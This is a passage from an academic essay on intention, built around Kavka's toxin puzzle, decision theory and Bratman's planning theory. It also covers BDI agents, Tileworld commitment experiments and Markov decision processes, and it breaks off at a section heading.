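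These figures compare kinds of agent rather than acts. By the afternoon each agent can see its account balance, and whatever the balance is, the agent will be $10,000 better off if it doesn't drink, so causal decision theory recommends not drinking. Evidential decision theory does too, because once an agent has checked its balance, drinking gives it no further evidence about the money. In this respect the toxin case is closer to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

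The forecast reading also fits Kavka's story badly. He says that the recipient may change her mind after she has the money, which suggests that someone could intend at midnight to drink and then not do it. On the forecast reading, anyone who doesn't drink never intended to. Kavka even considers that past winners may have drunk less often than past losers. That record makes sense if the scanner detects intentions, but if it predicts drinking, it has done worse than chance.

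On the control reading, an intention is a separate state that exists at midnight and will govern what the agent does later. This gives the scanner something to detect, but it doesn't solve the puzzle of how to form that state. If the agent stores the instruction "drink" and checks its payoffs again in the afternoon, it will drop the instruction because not drinking has a higher payoff. If it also turns off the check, it will drink, but turning off the check is not very different from hiring the hypnotist.

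### Forming an intention as a move in the tree

A decision tree normally attaches payoffs to outcomes alone, so it cannot represent a reward for intending. Van Hees and Roy first let payoffs depend on the agent's plan as well. They write ρ(h, p) for the payoff when events take course h and the agent follows plan p. A plan has autonomous effects if ρ(h, p) ≠ ρ(h, p′) for another plan p′ that prescribes the same acts along h. In the coin tree, someone might pay a bonus of 5 to any agent whose plan includes picking 100 after tails. If the coin lands heads, an agent with that plan gets 105 and an agent that planned to pick 0 gets 100, although both have done the same things.

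The agent in this model starts with its intentions already formed, so the model still doesn't represent the toxin case. Van Hees and Roy therefore make forming an intention a move in the tree. The agent first chooses whether to form the intention to drink. If it does, it gets the million and later chooses whether to drink. If it doesn't, they assume for simplicity that it gets neither the money nor the vial.

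Postulate 6 connects the two choices. Let int(a) be the move of forming the intention to do a. If a plan p in Mₐ chooses int(a) at one choice point, and a is available at a later choice point h′, then p must choose a at h′. A rational agent does not plan both to make a commitment and to break it. Postulate 6 conflicts with Postulate 5, which allows the agent to intend a plan only if it also intends every better one. With the illness valued at $10,000 as before, the complete plans are as follows.

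| Plan | Payoff | Postulate 5 | Postulate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the intention, then drink | $990,000 | violated | satisfied |
| Form the intention, then do not drink | $1,000,000 | satisfied | violated |
| Do not form the intention | $0 | violated | satisfied |

An ideal agent has to intend one complete plan, but in the toxin puzzle no such plan is acceptable. Van Hees and Roy regard this as the central problem. The agent's intentions ought to be consistent with one another, and it ought to maximise its payoff, but here it cannot do both.

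Proposition 6.1 generalises the result to any tree in which the agent can form the intention to do a, and can later choose between a and a different act b. For every such tree, there is a payoff function for which Postulates 2, 4, 5 and 6 cannot all hold. One example is a payoff of 1 if the agent forms the intention to do a and then does b, and 0 otherwise. Every plan with a positive expected payoff then involves breaking the intention, so Postulate 5 requires the agent to break it, which Postulate 6 forbids.

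The proposition shows only that such payoffs are possible, and with ordinary payoffs an agent that intends to do something usually also does best by doing it. But a conflict can also arise in more ordinary cases than the toxin puzzle. Mintoff imagines an offer of $30 now for mowing someone's lawn while the owner is away for the next ten weeks. Suppose the owner pays only if he can tell that the agreement is sincere, and the two will never meet again. The other person gains by intending to mow the lawn but, once paid, gains by not mowing it.

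One can also question whether forming an intention belongs in the decision tree as a move. If it does, the agent can form an intention whenever doing so would benefit it, which Kavka denies. He thinks an agent cannot intend to drink the toxin if it knows it will choose not to. Removing that option from the tree also removes the conflict between the postulates. The ideal agent is then consistent, but it does not get the million dollars.

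### Whether to follow through

Some philosophers think a rational agent can win the million because it would go on to drink. In a 1994 passage that Mintoff quotes, David Gauthier proposed a test for when to keep a commitment. An agent may commit itself to an act that will not be the best one available when the time comes. It should then consider only acts compatible with the commitment, provided it expects its life to go better by keeping the commitment than if it had never made one. It may not compare keeping the commitment with breaking it after collecting the benefits.

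The passage is about commitments in general, but it applies easily to the toxin puzzle. An agent that forms the intention and drinks gains the equivalent of $990,000, while one that makes no commitment gains nothing. By Gauthier's test, then, the agent should form the intention and drink.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice supports the same conclusion. *Bratman on Intending*, a student paper by Alberts, describes resolution as a policy of following through on a plan if it was the best one to adopt, unless unexpected information or a change in basic values has intervened. Alberts says an agent with this policy can form the intention to drink the toxin and must then drink it. That McClennen would agree is an inference from the general policy. He and Gauthier did each respond to the puzzle, and Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both responses.

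The obvious difficulty is that by the afternoon the agent already has the money, and the only consideration in favor of drinking the toxin is that it intended to. Sobel finds it mysterious how an intention could make such an act rational and compares the idea to magic. Gauthier's defenders can answer that agents who reason as he recommends end up richer because others can rely on them. The critic already accepts this, but doubts that it gives the agent a reason to drink once the money has arrived.

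An orthodox decision-theoretic agent could avoid the dispute by valuing steadfastness for its own sake. Suppose it assigns a bonus worth $20,000 to doing what it earlier intended. Once it intends to drink, drinking beats not drinking by $10,000, so it can form the intention and know that it will follow through. Sobel thinks many people are a little like this. Kavka's story rules out such a bonus because his recipient takes no pride in keeping promises to herself. Mintoff also objects that the bonus makes an agent too rigid. Someone who has picked one of two equally good roads, and then hears that the other has become slightly quicker, would stay on the slower road to collect the bonus, even if changing her mind took no effort.

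Bratman thinks a rational agent would not drink. According to Alberts, he argued in 1999 that resolution ignores the fact that agents act at a particular time, when the money is already theirs or already lost. But under his no-regret condition, an agent should keep to an earlier intention, despite her present preference, if she will later be glad she did and would regret giving it up. Suppose Ann likes to read after dinner and knows she can't concentrate if she has more than one beer, so before dinner she plans to have only one. After the first she prefers a second, but she should keep to her plan because she will be glad later if she stops at one and will regret it if she doesn't. An agent that doesn't drink the toxin will have nothing to regret, so the condition gives it no reason to drink.

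Whether Bratman's agent forms the intention at midnight is less clear. Alberts takes Bratman to hold that an ideal agent forms the intention, takes the money and then does not drink. Alberts objects that the agent knows at midnight that it will not drink, and so cannot intend to. But Alberts may be misreading Bratman. Alberts's paper also mentions a linking principle, under which a rational agent that plans an act should not suppose that it will fail to perform it in the circumstances it has planned for. If Bratman accepts that principle, his agent cannot rationally form the intention, because it knows it will not drink, and so it does not get the million.

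### Belief as the obstacle

Kavka's recipient has no reason to drink, but she also expects not to drink, and that expectation might be what prevents her from intending to. Mele (1992) argues for this diagnosis in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. He uses the modest principle that nobody can intend to do something she believes she won't, or probably won't, do. The missing reason and the belief normally go together, since people who know they will have no reason to drink a toxin also expect not to try. Mele constructs a case to separate them.

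An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks every non-lethal toxin near him. Sometimes Ted mistakes the toxin for iced tea or drinks it in his sleep. The genius intervenes unless he knows that Ted will drink the toxin intentionally. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to be ill anyway, so he might as well intend to drink and collect the million. Ted is convinced that he will have no reason to drink, but he does not believe that he won't drink. He never drops an intention without a reason, and he has no reason to drop this one, because doing so would not spare him the illness.

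Mele concludes that Ted can form the intention, win the money and then drink intentionally without having a reason to drink. If so, Kavka is wrong that intentions always rest on reasons for acting, though his claim may hold for nearly everyone.

One might object that Ted can't intend something that will happen regardless. Mele replies that it is still up to Ted whether he drinks intentionally or unintentionally. This answers the objection only if a person can choose to do something intentionally when, apart from the prize, doing it unintentionally would have the same consequences for him. Mele compares the choice to picking between two equally good options by tossing a coin. His explanation of why ordinary people fail doesn't depend on Ted's success, so readers who find the reply unconvincing can still accept it.

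Ted's situation is outlandish, but Kavka pointed out to Mele that it resembles one in nuclear deterrence, the subject that had led Kavka to the puzzle. A president might be convinced that his generals would retaliate after a large nuclear attack whatever he ordered. He could then form and announce the intention to retaliate because of its deterrent effect, even if he saw no reason to actually retaliate.

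Mele's principle makes the prize especially hard to win for an ideal decision-theoretic agent, which can always work out what it will choose in the afternoon. A bounded agent that had not yet thought about the afternoon might do better. It could plan to drink, pass the scan and only later notice that drinking was pointless. It would have won without forgetting anything, but only because it had failed to work out something that Kavka's recipient sees almost at once.

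### Agents that take their own decisions into account

Spohn (2012) argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that a causal decision theorist can drink the toxin without changing her theory of rationality. In his version, the reward is $10,000 and the illness lasts a few hours. An ordinary model of the case contains drinking, the illness it causes, the scanner's reading and the reward that depends on the reading. Drinking causes nothing good in this model, so the agent should not drink.

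But the model leaves out the decision itself. Spohn adds a variable for the agent's whole state of mind when it decides, including the beliefs and desires that lead to the decision. He calls the result a reflexive decision model, because the agent represents its own decision as one cause among others. What the agent should decide then depends on when it decides. If it decides only once it is in front of the glass, it is too late to influence the scanner, and it should decide not to drink. If it decides before midnight, its decision affects both the scanner's reading and whether it drinks. It should then decide to drink, because that decision causes both the reward and the illness, and the reward is worth more.

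Removing the decision from this second model leaves drinking and the scanner's reading correlated, as if the act influenced the earlier reading. Spohn calls this leftover connection a shadow arrow. The correlation comes from a common cause, so nothing travels backwards in time. He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If having decided to take one box causes both the prediction and the choice, the agent should decide to take one box. Spohn admits that this is less natural when the agent first hears about the boxes while standing in front of them, because it would have to have been committed all along without ever having thought about the matter.

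The argument is sound if an agent can decide early, but that condition is demanding. For Spohn, being decided includes intending to keep the decision and refusing to reconsider it, so an agent that expects to decide again in the afternoon has not yet decided. Kavka's recipient can accept this and still say that she cannot be decided in that sense, because she can foresee what she will prefer tomorrow. Spohn answers that people often settle things well in advance and then carry them out. This is true, but in most of those cases the reasons for the act still hold when the time comes.

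In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, an agent can adopt the most useful predisposition at the moment of choice, without binding itself beforehand. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of that function. The agent and the model are like two calculators working on the same sum, so if the agent's result is "one box", the model's almost certainly will be too. The agent therefore takes one box.

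Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a case where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The lesion does not model anyone's decisions, so a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking smokes.

We can infer from these two cases that the theory's advice about the toxin depends on how the scanner works. If the scanner models the procedure the agent will use in the afternoon, it is like Newcomb's predictor, so the agent should drink and can expect $980,000 instead of $10,000. If it detects a brain state at midnight that would be the same whatever the procedure's output in the afternoon, it is like the lesion, and the agent should not drink. The agent will have seen its bank balance by the afternoon, but this should make no difference. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing even when both boxes are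 transparent.

Schwarz thinks taking both boxes is the rational choice, although nearly everyone who does so leaves with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, and Schwarz does not. Gauthier and Sobel disagree on the same point, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier and Spohn among those who had similar ideas before them. *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* counts functional decision theory among the theories that let an agent use information about its own future decisions, and notes that none of them is generally accepted.

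For the question of intention, the important difference between Spohn's theory and functional decision theory is whether the agent must have made a decision by midnight. Spohn's agent wins because it has made one, which persists and later causes it to drink. The functional decision theorist wins because of how it will reason the next day, so it need not have decided anything about the toxin by midnight, provided the scanner can work out what it will do.

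### A program whose code the billionaire reads

Suppose the agent is a program, and the billionaire has an engineer read its code instead of scanning a brain at midnight. She correctly concludes that the program will send a robot body to drink the toxin, which will impair the program for a day. Does the program intend to drink the toxin, or is it merely disposed to?

The case for an intention is strongest if the program has done something like making up its mind. Suppose that at eleven o'clock it compared its options, calculated that an instruction to drink would earn it the million, and wrote "drink at three" into its own code, to run without a further check. The instruction specifies a particular act, came from weighing advantages, and will cause the act. The program may also rely on it in other planning, for example by moving tomorrow evening's work to the day after. People who intend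 to do something unpleasant behave in much the same way. It also doesn't matter that the engineer can find the instruction by reading the code, since Kavka's scanner finds human intentions by reading brains.

The contract might still disqualify the program for using a trick. Kavka excludes hypnosis, and a program that rewrites itself so that it can't do otherwise may be doing something equivalent. But if the program always plans by writing instructions that run without a check, rewriting its code is its normal way of deciding.

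Ted's case is a good argument for the other side. He is certain to drink before he forms any intention, so an engineer who examined him and the evil genius together could predict the drinking and pay him on the spot. A program might likewise be certain to drink because of a bug. Correctly predicting an act from an agent's state therefore does not show that the state is an intention.

Mintoff's criticism of Sobel supports this answer even for the program that wrote its own instruction. Sobel suggests that someone could make an irrevocable decision not to answer the door, as if she had mentally handcuffed herself to the stove. Mintoff replies that being unable to do otherwise is not an intention. The handcuffed woman may badly want to open the door. She can't reconsider, and she doesn't reason from her inability to further steps towards keeping the door shut. Similarly, at three o'clock the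 program will prefer not to drink but will drink anyway.

But Mintoff grants that a person might form an ordinary intention first and then make it impossible to revoke. Her state would still favour the act and guide her planning, so it could remain an intention. He argues that her action would not be intentional if only desires and preferences, together with beliefs, can give reasons for acting. Gauthier would reject that assumption, because he thinks commitments give reasons of their own. So there is a better case for attributing an intention to a program that uses its instruction in planning than to the handcuffed woman, even if the program can no longer change course.

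A program that follows functional decision theory has a weaker claim to having an intention. At midnight its code may contain only a general rule for choosing, with nothing about toxins, though the engineer can deduce from the rule that it will drink. It seems better to say that the program is disposed to drink and will form the intention, if it forms one at all, when it considers the offer. Someone who accepts Spohn's suggestion about Newcomb's problem could say instead that the program was committed all along. Spohn points out that people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it, and he thinks they can be decided about what to do in the same way. But the rule also settles how the program would respond to every other offer anyone might make. If that is enough for intending, the program has a vast number of intentions about offers it will never receive.

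The engineer predicts that the program with the bug, the one with the general rule and the one that wrote itself an instruction will all drink the toxin. She needs more than that prediction to decide which of them intends to drink it. For example, she could find out what each program would do if it learned at ten in the morning that the toxin was lethal.

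## Intention as commitment to a plan, in people and in programs

To tell which of the toxin-drinking programs intends to drink, the engineer needs an account of what an intention does besides producing the act. Bratman's planning theory (1987) is the most developed account of this kind. It treats intentions as elements of partial plans and explains what it is to have an intention largely by describing how it shapes the agent's later thinking.

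### Between the decision and the act

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman uses the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because of this intention, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He could take a cab or a bus after seeing his friend, and he compares these for speed, convenience and cost, much as decision theory describes.

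His intention to fly has prompted him to look for means, and his intention to see his friend has ruled out an incompatible option. Intentions also control action. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. Intentions resist reconsideration too, so once he has settled on Sunday evening, he doesn't keep asking himself whether Monday would be better. Wanting to fly home on Sunday, however strongly, need not have any of these effects.

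A decision-theoretic agent might also avoid the limousine, but typically by comparing all three options and counting the missed meeting as a disadvantage. Bratman says intentions provide "framework reasons", which help determine the options an agent considers but do not add to the case for or against them. A traveller who reasons this way can reach the same outcome with less to work out.

Two norms go with these roles. The first is consistency. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) calls an agent's intentions weakly consistent if they fit together into an internally consistent plan, and strongly consistent if the agent could also carry out that plan in a world where its beliefs are true. Rational intentions should normally be strongly consistent. Someone who intends to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, is making a mistake because her intentions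 are consistent with each other but not with her belief about how much time she has.

The other norm, means-end coherence, requires an agent to fill in its plans with whatever steps it believes are now necessary. The traveller does nothing wrong if on Friday he hasn't yet chosen between the cab and the bus. But if he still intends to fly on Sunday evening and has done nothing about getting to the airport by the time he must leave, his plan is incoherent.

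The consistency norm also separates intending from trying. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and there is a reward for hitting either. She can't hit both, because the games are linked and shut down if both targets are about to be hit together. Suppose she has a 0.2 chance of an accurate shot in each game, independently of the other. Playing one game gives her a 0.2 chance of the reward, and playing both gives her 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so an expected utility maximiser plays both, which seems reasonable. But if she intended to hit each target, her intentions would be inconsistent with her belief that she can't hit both. Bratman concludes that she doesn't intend to hit either target in particular, even though she tries to hit each and may hit one intentionally. On his theory, an agent's best plan can therefore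 include trying for outcomes that the agent doesn't intend.

### When to reconsider

An intention is of little use if the agent reconsiders it at every opportunity, but dangerous if the agent never reconsiders it. Suppose a woman decides to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, and finds when she arrives that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can still afford them. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable, which would suggest that she has no general reason to stick to hers once the facts turn out differently.

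Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out the burden of reconsidering. Thinking again takes time, and she may have arranged the rest of her evening around the theatre. Reconsidering gains her nothing if she would still choose the theatre, and if she would switch to the concert, the improvement may not be worth the trouble. For example, if the concert would now be better by the equivalent of $5, but reorganising the evening would cost her the equivalent of $8, she does better not to reopen the question. It can thus be reasonable for her to go to the theatre even though, starting from scratch at the door, she would reasonably have chosen the concert, and this is central to what Bratman means by commitment.

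She usually can't find out which case she is in without doing the thinking she wants to avoid. People therefore rely on habits, which Bratman assesses by how well they serve the agent's rational desires in the long run. The benefits include coordination as well as saved effort. We are more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely cancels, and an author can justify early sacrifices for a book if she knows she won't abandon it at the first excuse.

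Sometimes a generally useful habit obviously gives the wrong result. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule-worship" for keeping a rule in such cases, when their only reason for having the rule was its good consequences. Bratman avoids a similar charge by restricting his theory. If it is obvious to an agent that she would do better to reconsider, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she should reconsider. Bratman rejects McClennen's advice to drink the toxin for the same reason.

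Bratman conjectures that the restriction may be unnecessary for machines. An engineer can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans works best overall, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep to a plan that is obviously no longer the best. The engineer justifies the strategy and the machine follows it, so no single agent has to accept the strategy because of its consequences and then ignore the consequences of a particular act. A well-designed program might therefore be more firmly committed to its plans than a person could reasonably be.

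### Why ideal agents have little need of intentions

Bratman gives two reasons why people decide what to do in advance instead of waiting until they have to act. They have limited time and ability to deliberate when the moment for action arrives, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own future actions.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent with limited resources deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change and undermine the assumptions it started from. Existing plans reduce this problem by giving the agent a definite question to work on and fewer options to compare. But Bratman et al. grant that an agent with unlimited resources could perhaps compute, at each instant, which available course of action has the highest expected utility. Cariani infers in *Intention Reconsideration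 in Artificial Agents* that designers don't need a separate process to screen options before deliberation when computation is effectively unlimited for the task.

Making an agent more ideal can make it less like a person who intends something. On the planning theory, human intending is mostly a way of coping with limits that an ideal agent doesn't have, rather than a rough version of what that agent does perfectly. As an agent computes faster, it has less reason to exclude options without comparing them, and an ideal agent has no need for the partial plans that van Hees and Roy's model leaves out.

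Coordination complicates this argument. Suppose two ideal agents want to meet and don't care at which of two stations. Their utilities don't determine where to go, and more computing power won't help, because the best station for each depends on where the other goes. They have to agree on one. Once they do, each maximises expected utility by going there if it expects the other to do the same. A lasting belief about the agreement could then make a lasting intention unnecessary. Ideal agents may need some way to settle such cases, but it is less clear that they need commitment in Bratman's sense.

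A defender of the ideal agent can reply that it still has a plan, whether or not it needs one. Some formal models give agents such a plan. *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios*, by Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, treats an agent's intentions as a strategy that covers every possible state, and assumes that agents do only what they intend. In one example, three agents can use a rocket to move cargo between London and Paris. The rocket starts in London without fuel, and only one of the agents can refuel it. If that agent intends to stay idle in every state, the rocket never leaves.

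These intentions are useful for predicting what will happen, but they have no stability because agents can revise them freely. In the model, an agent that adopts one strategy and then another ends up exactly as if it had adopted only the later one. On Bratman's theory, the earlier intention should have affected whether the agent considered the later strategy at all.

The reply also has the same problem as Roy's comparison with strategies, because a strategy is not the same thing as adopting it. Bratman notes in his 1984 paper that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure or the state of mind of someone who has a plan. The definition of an ideal agent guarantees only a plan in the first sense.

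### Three programs that deliver the same parcel

A hypothetical robot has to carry a parcel from a post room to a third-floor office. The east corridor takes ten minutes and the west corridor takes twelve. We can run the robot with any of three programs.

The *planner* compares the routes once, stores the plan to deliver the parcel by the east corridor, and keeps it unless one of a few listed events occurs, such as a blockage or a cancelled delivery. It works out details as it goes and rejects jobs that conflict with the plan. The *recalculator* compares all its options at every step, takes the first step of the best one, and deletes the calculation. The *table program* looks up the robot's position in a table that an engineer has prepared and performs the act listed there.

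On an ordinary day, the robot takes the east corridor, uses the lift and arrives after ten minutes whichever program is running, so nobody watching could tell the programs apart. On the planning theory, however, only the planner intends to deliver the parcel by the east corridor, because only it has a state that controls its conduct, resists reconsideration, prompts it to look for means and excludes other options. The recalculator has preferences and makes a series of choices. The table program has instructions for each position but doesn't compare anything, and any plan to use the east corridor was the engineer's.

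Carrying on is poor evidence of commitment, because the recalculator carries on too. After two minutes in the east corridor, it has eight minutes left that way, while going back and taking the west corridor would take fourteen. Each step gives it more reason to continue. To tell the programs apart, we need to change something while they are on their way.

Suppose that after two minutes someone opens a door that cuts the west route to five minutes from the post room. Going back would now take 2 + 5 = 7 minutes, while continuing would take 8. The recalculator turns round. The planner continues because a one-minute saving isn't one of the events that make it reconsider, and the table program continues because its table lists only positions. Other changes would make the planner and the table program behave differently.

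| Change during the delivery | Planner | Recalculator | Table program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new door would save one minute | Carries on | Turns back | Carries on |
| Someone offers a slightly more valuable job that conflicts with the delivery | Rejects it without comparing values | Compares the two and takes the new job | Ignores the offer |
| The lift breaks down | Looks for another way up | Looks for another way up if delivery is still the best option | Keeps pressing the button |

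These differences depend on how simple the programs are. An engineer could add rows to the table for the open door, the offer and the broken lift. The recalculator would carry on past the open door if it added a penalty of more than one minute for turning round. With enough such adjustments, any of the programs could behave like another in any short list of tests.

Changing what the program has stored is more informative. While the robot is still in the post room, we could change "east" to "west" in the planner's plan and leave everything else as it was. If the plan controls what the robot does, the robot will go west. The recalculator has no earlier decision to change. We could change the table, but this would change what the robot does whenever it is in that position, not just today.

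A table could have separate rows for "started east" and "started west". The robot would then need to keep a record of which way it had started, and that record would partly fill the role of the planner's stored plan. This result is reasonable for a theory that defines intentions by their roles, because different mechanisms can fill the same role.

### Building the theory into a program

In a 1988 paper, Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed a design for a planning agent, later known as the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture (IRMA). The agent has separate stores for its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for getting things done. It can know a recipe without being committed to using it.

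Suppose the agent has decided to read a certain book today. A means-end reasoner detects that the plan is incomplete and proposes borrowing the book from the library or buying it. An opportunity analyser proposes options when the world changes. A compatibility filter checks each proposal against the plans the agent already has. A deliberation process then weighs the proposals that pass and adds its choice to the agent's plans as a new intention.

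Leaving plans partial makes the filter less restrictive. An agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch can still plan to buy the book, since it could pay by card. The two plans conflict only if it has already decided to pay cash for the book.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save no effort. It might, for example, check only whether two activities overlap in time. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a simple filter may let through some incompatible options and block some compatible ones. An override mechanism also lets through an incompatible option if it meets one of several conditions fixed beforehand, and the agent can then reconsider its existing intention. An agent whose override is too sensitive spends its time deliberating about options it will reject, while one whose override isn't sensitive enough misses options it would have adopted.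 Even so, missing such an option may be better than stopping to deliberate.

The 1988 paper does not specify exactly what should trigger the override. Cariani proposes that the agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. He imagines someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and then hears that a favourite artist will be playing near Washington. On his proposal, her enthusiasm for the artist could be enough for her to reconsider before comparing the two trips as a whole. The check can't perfectly predict her decision, because then she wouldn't need to deliberate.

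The architecture leaves open how deliberation works, and Cariani assumes that it calculates expected value. An agent's plans can therefore limit which options it deliberates about, while it maximises expected utility among those options. So calculating expected utility doesn't prevent a decision-theoretic agent from having intentions in Bratman's sense, but comparing every option afresh at every step does.

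Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took a more logical approach, summed up in their phrase "intention is choice with commitment". Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, explain commitment by specifying when an agent can drop its goals. An agent has a *persistent goal* that p if

- it believes that p is not true now,
- it has the goal that p will be true later, and
- it will not drop that goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

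Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to have done the action and to have believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes doing the action by accident.

A robot with a persistent goal of bringing Alice tea would keep trying even after she said she no longer wanted any. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a version of the persistent goal that depends on a further condition, such as Alice's wanting tea. The robot may then drop the goal when it learns that she doesn't want any.

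The definition specifies how long the goal must last, but not what must keep it in place. At every step of an uneventful day, the recalculator has the goal of delivering the parcel, until it believes it has done so. It seems to satisfy the definition, even though it would have abandoned the parcel if offered a slightly better job. We could also require that the goal would have survived such an offer, but then we would have to say which offers it must survive, which is Bratman's question about when reconsideration is reasonable.

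### Belief-desire-intention agents

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff treated intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of belief and goals. Rao and Georgeff also distinguished degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it stops believing success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it if it no longer has the goal.

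Programs built along these lines are called belief-desire-intention agents, or BDI agents. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues describe the model as possibly the best known and most studied one of agents that reason about what to do, at least in their own research community. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, list its usual components, which together give the following loop:

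1. The agent perceives something and revises its beliefs.
2. It generates options from its beliefs and its current intentions. In this model, the options are its desires.
3. It uses its beliefs, desires and current intentions to decide which intentions to have now.
4. It chooses an action that serves those intentions, performs it and returns to step 1.

At steps 2 and 3, the agent's earlier intentions influence what it considers and what it decides. If a programmer removed this influence, the agent would choose afresh each time, and its "intention" would only be the option it had just selected. The program would still fit the decision definition but no longer fit Bratman's theory.

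An agent that goes through the whole loop every time reconsiders constantly. To make it more committed, a programmer can let it skip steps 2 and 3 for a while and carry out the current plan. How often it should skip them depends on its environment, and researchers have studied this by experiment.

### How much commitment pays in the Tileworld

The Tileworld is a simulated grid with holes, tiles and obstacles, in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) as a way to test strategies for controlling an agent's reasoning. The world changes while the agent is reasoning, so a good plan can be out of date by the time it is ready.

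In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld without tiles, where the agent scores by reaching a hole. Holes appear and disappear at random, but the agent always knows where they are and plans a complete route to one. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how much time the agent needed to make a plan, and how long it followed a plan before reconsidering. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before making another, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness by the share of the available points it scored.

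Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly. Planning time also mattered, because a cautious agent has to plan much more often.

Suppose a hole is eight moves away and making a plan takes two time steps. A bold agent reaches the hole after 2 + 8 = 10 steps. A cautious agent that plans again before every move needs 8 × (2 + 1) = 24. If the hole lasts for 20 steps, only the bold agent gets there in time. But if the hole disappears just after the agent's second move, the bold agent wastes six more moves walking to an empty square, whereas the cautious agent finds out when it next reconsiders. If planning took no time, both agents would need eight steps to reach a hole that stayed in place, and boldness would have no advantage.

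The experiments therefore support the claim that commitment can help a bounded agent, and show that the right amount depends on the circumstances. But they test only part of the planning theory. Kinny and Georgeff's results concern control and resistance to reconsideration. Tileworld agents plan a complete route to a single hole, so they don't have to fit several intentions together or fill in the means later.

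### Stored plans and Markov decision processes

Commitment strategies can be compared with one another, but to know how good any of them is we also need the best possible performance. A Markov decision process provides a way to calculate it. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). If β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the value of a state is

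U(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + β Σ T(s, a, s′) U(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A policy lists an action for every state, and the best policy always lists one that achieves this maximum. An agent with such a policy resembles the table program, except that its table covers every state and someone has done all the recalculator's work in advance.

In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present state and action. An agent that knows the state and has the best policy gains nothing by remembering what it had planned to do. This is a precise version of the claim that an ideal agent acting alone does not need intentions.

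But the table soon becomes enormous. In a simplified Tileworld with n × n squares, the agent can be in n² positions and any square may contain a hole, which gives n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million states, a 5 × 5 grid has over 800 million, and a 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons could calculate the best policy directly only up to about 4 × 4, so for larger grids they had to use approximations, such as a policy based on only the nearest few holes.

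On a 7 × 7 grid, Simari and Parsons's best approximate policy reached more holes than a BDI agent did, even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than the approximate policies when the world changed slowly, and never did worse, although it now needed two time steps for each plan. One of the approximate policies could consider only holes within three squares, while the BDI agent used the whole grid. Simari and Parsons call their approximations somewhat crude and their work preliminary. The results illustrate how a plan for one goal can be useful when an agent can't compute what to do in every state. They are not a general argument for stored plans in large worlds, because learned policies can now handle much larger problems.

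Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, also translate between the two kinds of agent. They get an intention from a policy by following the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, and stopping when the states no longer increase in value. The state where they stop is the intention, and the actions leading there are the plan. They get a policy from a set of plans by assigning the planned action to every state the plans pass through, and "do nothing" to every other state. They admit that this policy won't be very good.

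They argue that if a BDI agent always chose the best goal and the best plan for it, its plans would match the best policy, provided that both methods break ties in the same way. But when actions can fail, the agent can't tell which goal is best until it has worked out how much effort each one would take and how likely it is to succeed. BDI agents normally choose a goal first and look for means afterwards, so they don't have to plan for every possible goal. The two kinds of agent match exactly only if the BDI agent does all of that planning before it chooses.

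Translating a policy into intentions lets us describe an agent that follows the policy as if it had intentions, but it doesn't give the agent an internal state that plays the role of an intention. If an action fails and the agent ends up in an unexpected situation, the policy already specifies what to do there. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, by contrast, has to decide whether to keep its intention, and may need a new plan to achieve it.

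Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, also applies the idea of intention to agents in Markov decision processes. He proposes an "intention quotient" to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. The quotient may be good for that purpose, but a high score would not by itself be evidence that the agent had committed to a plan in Bratman's sense.

### When a data structure deserves the name

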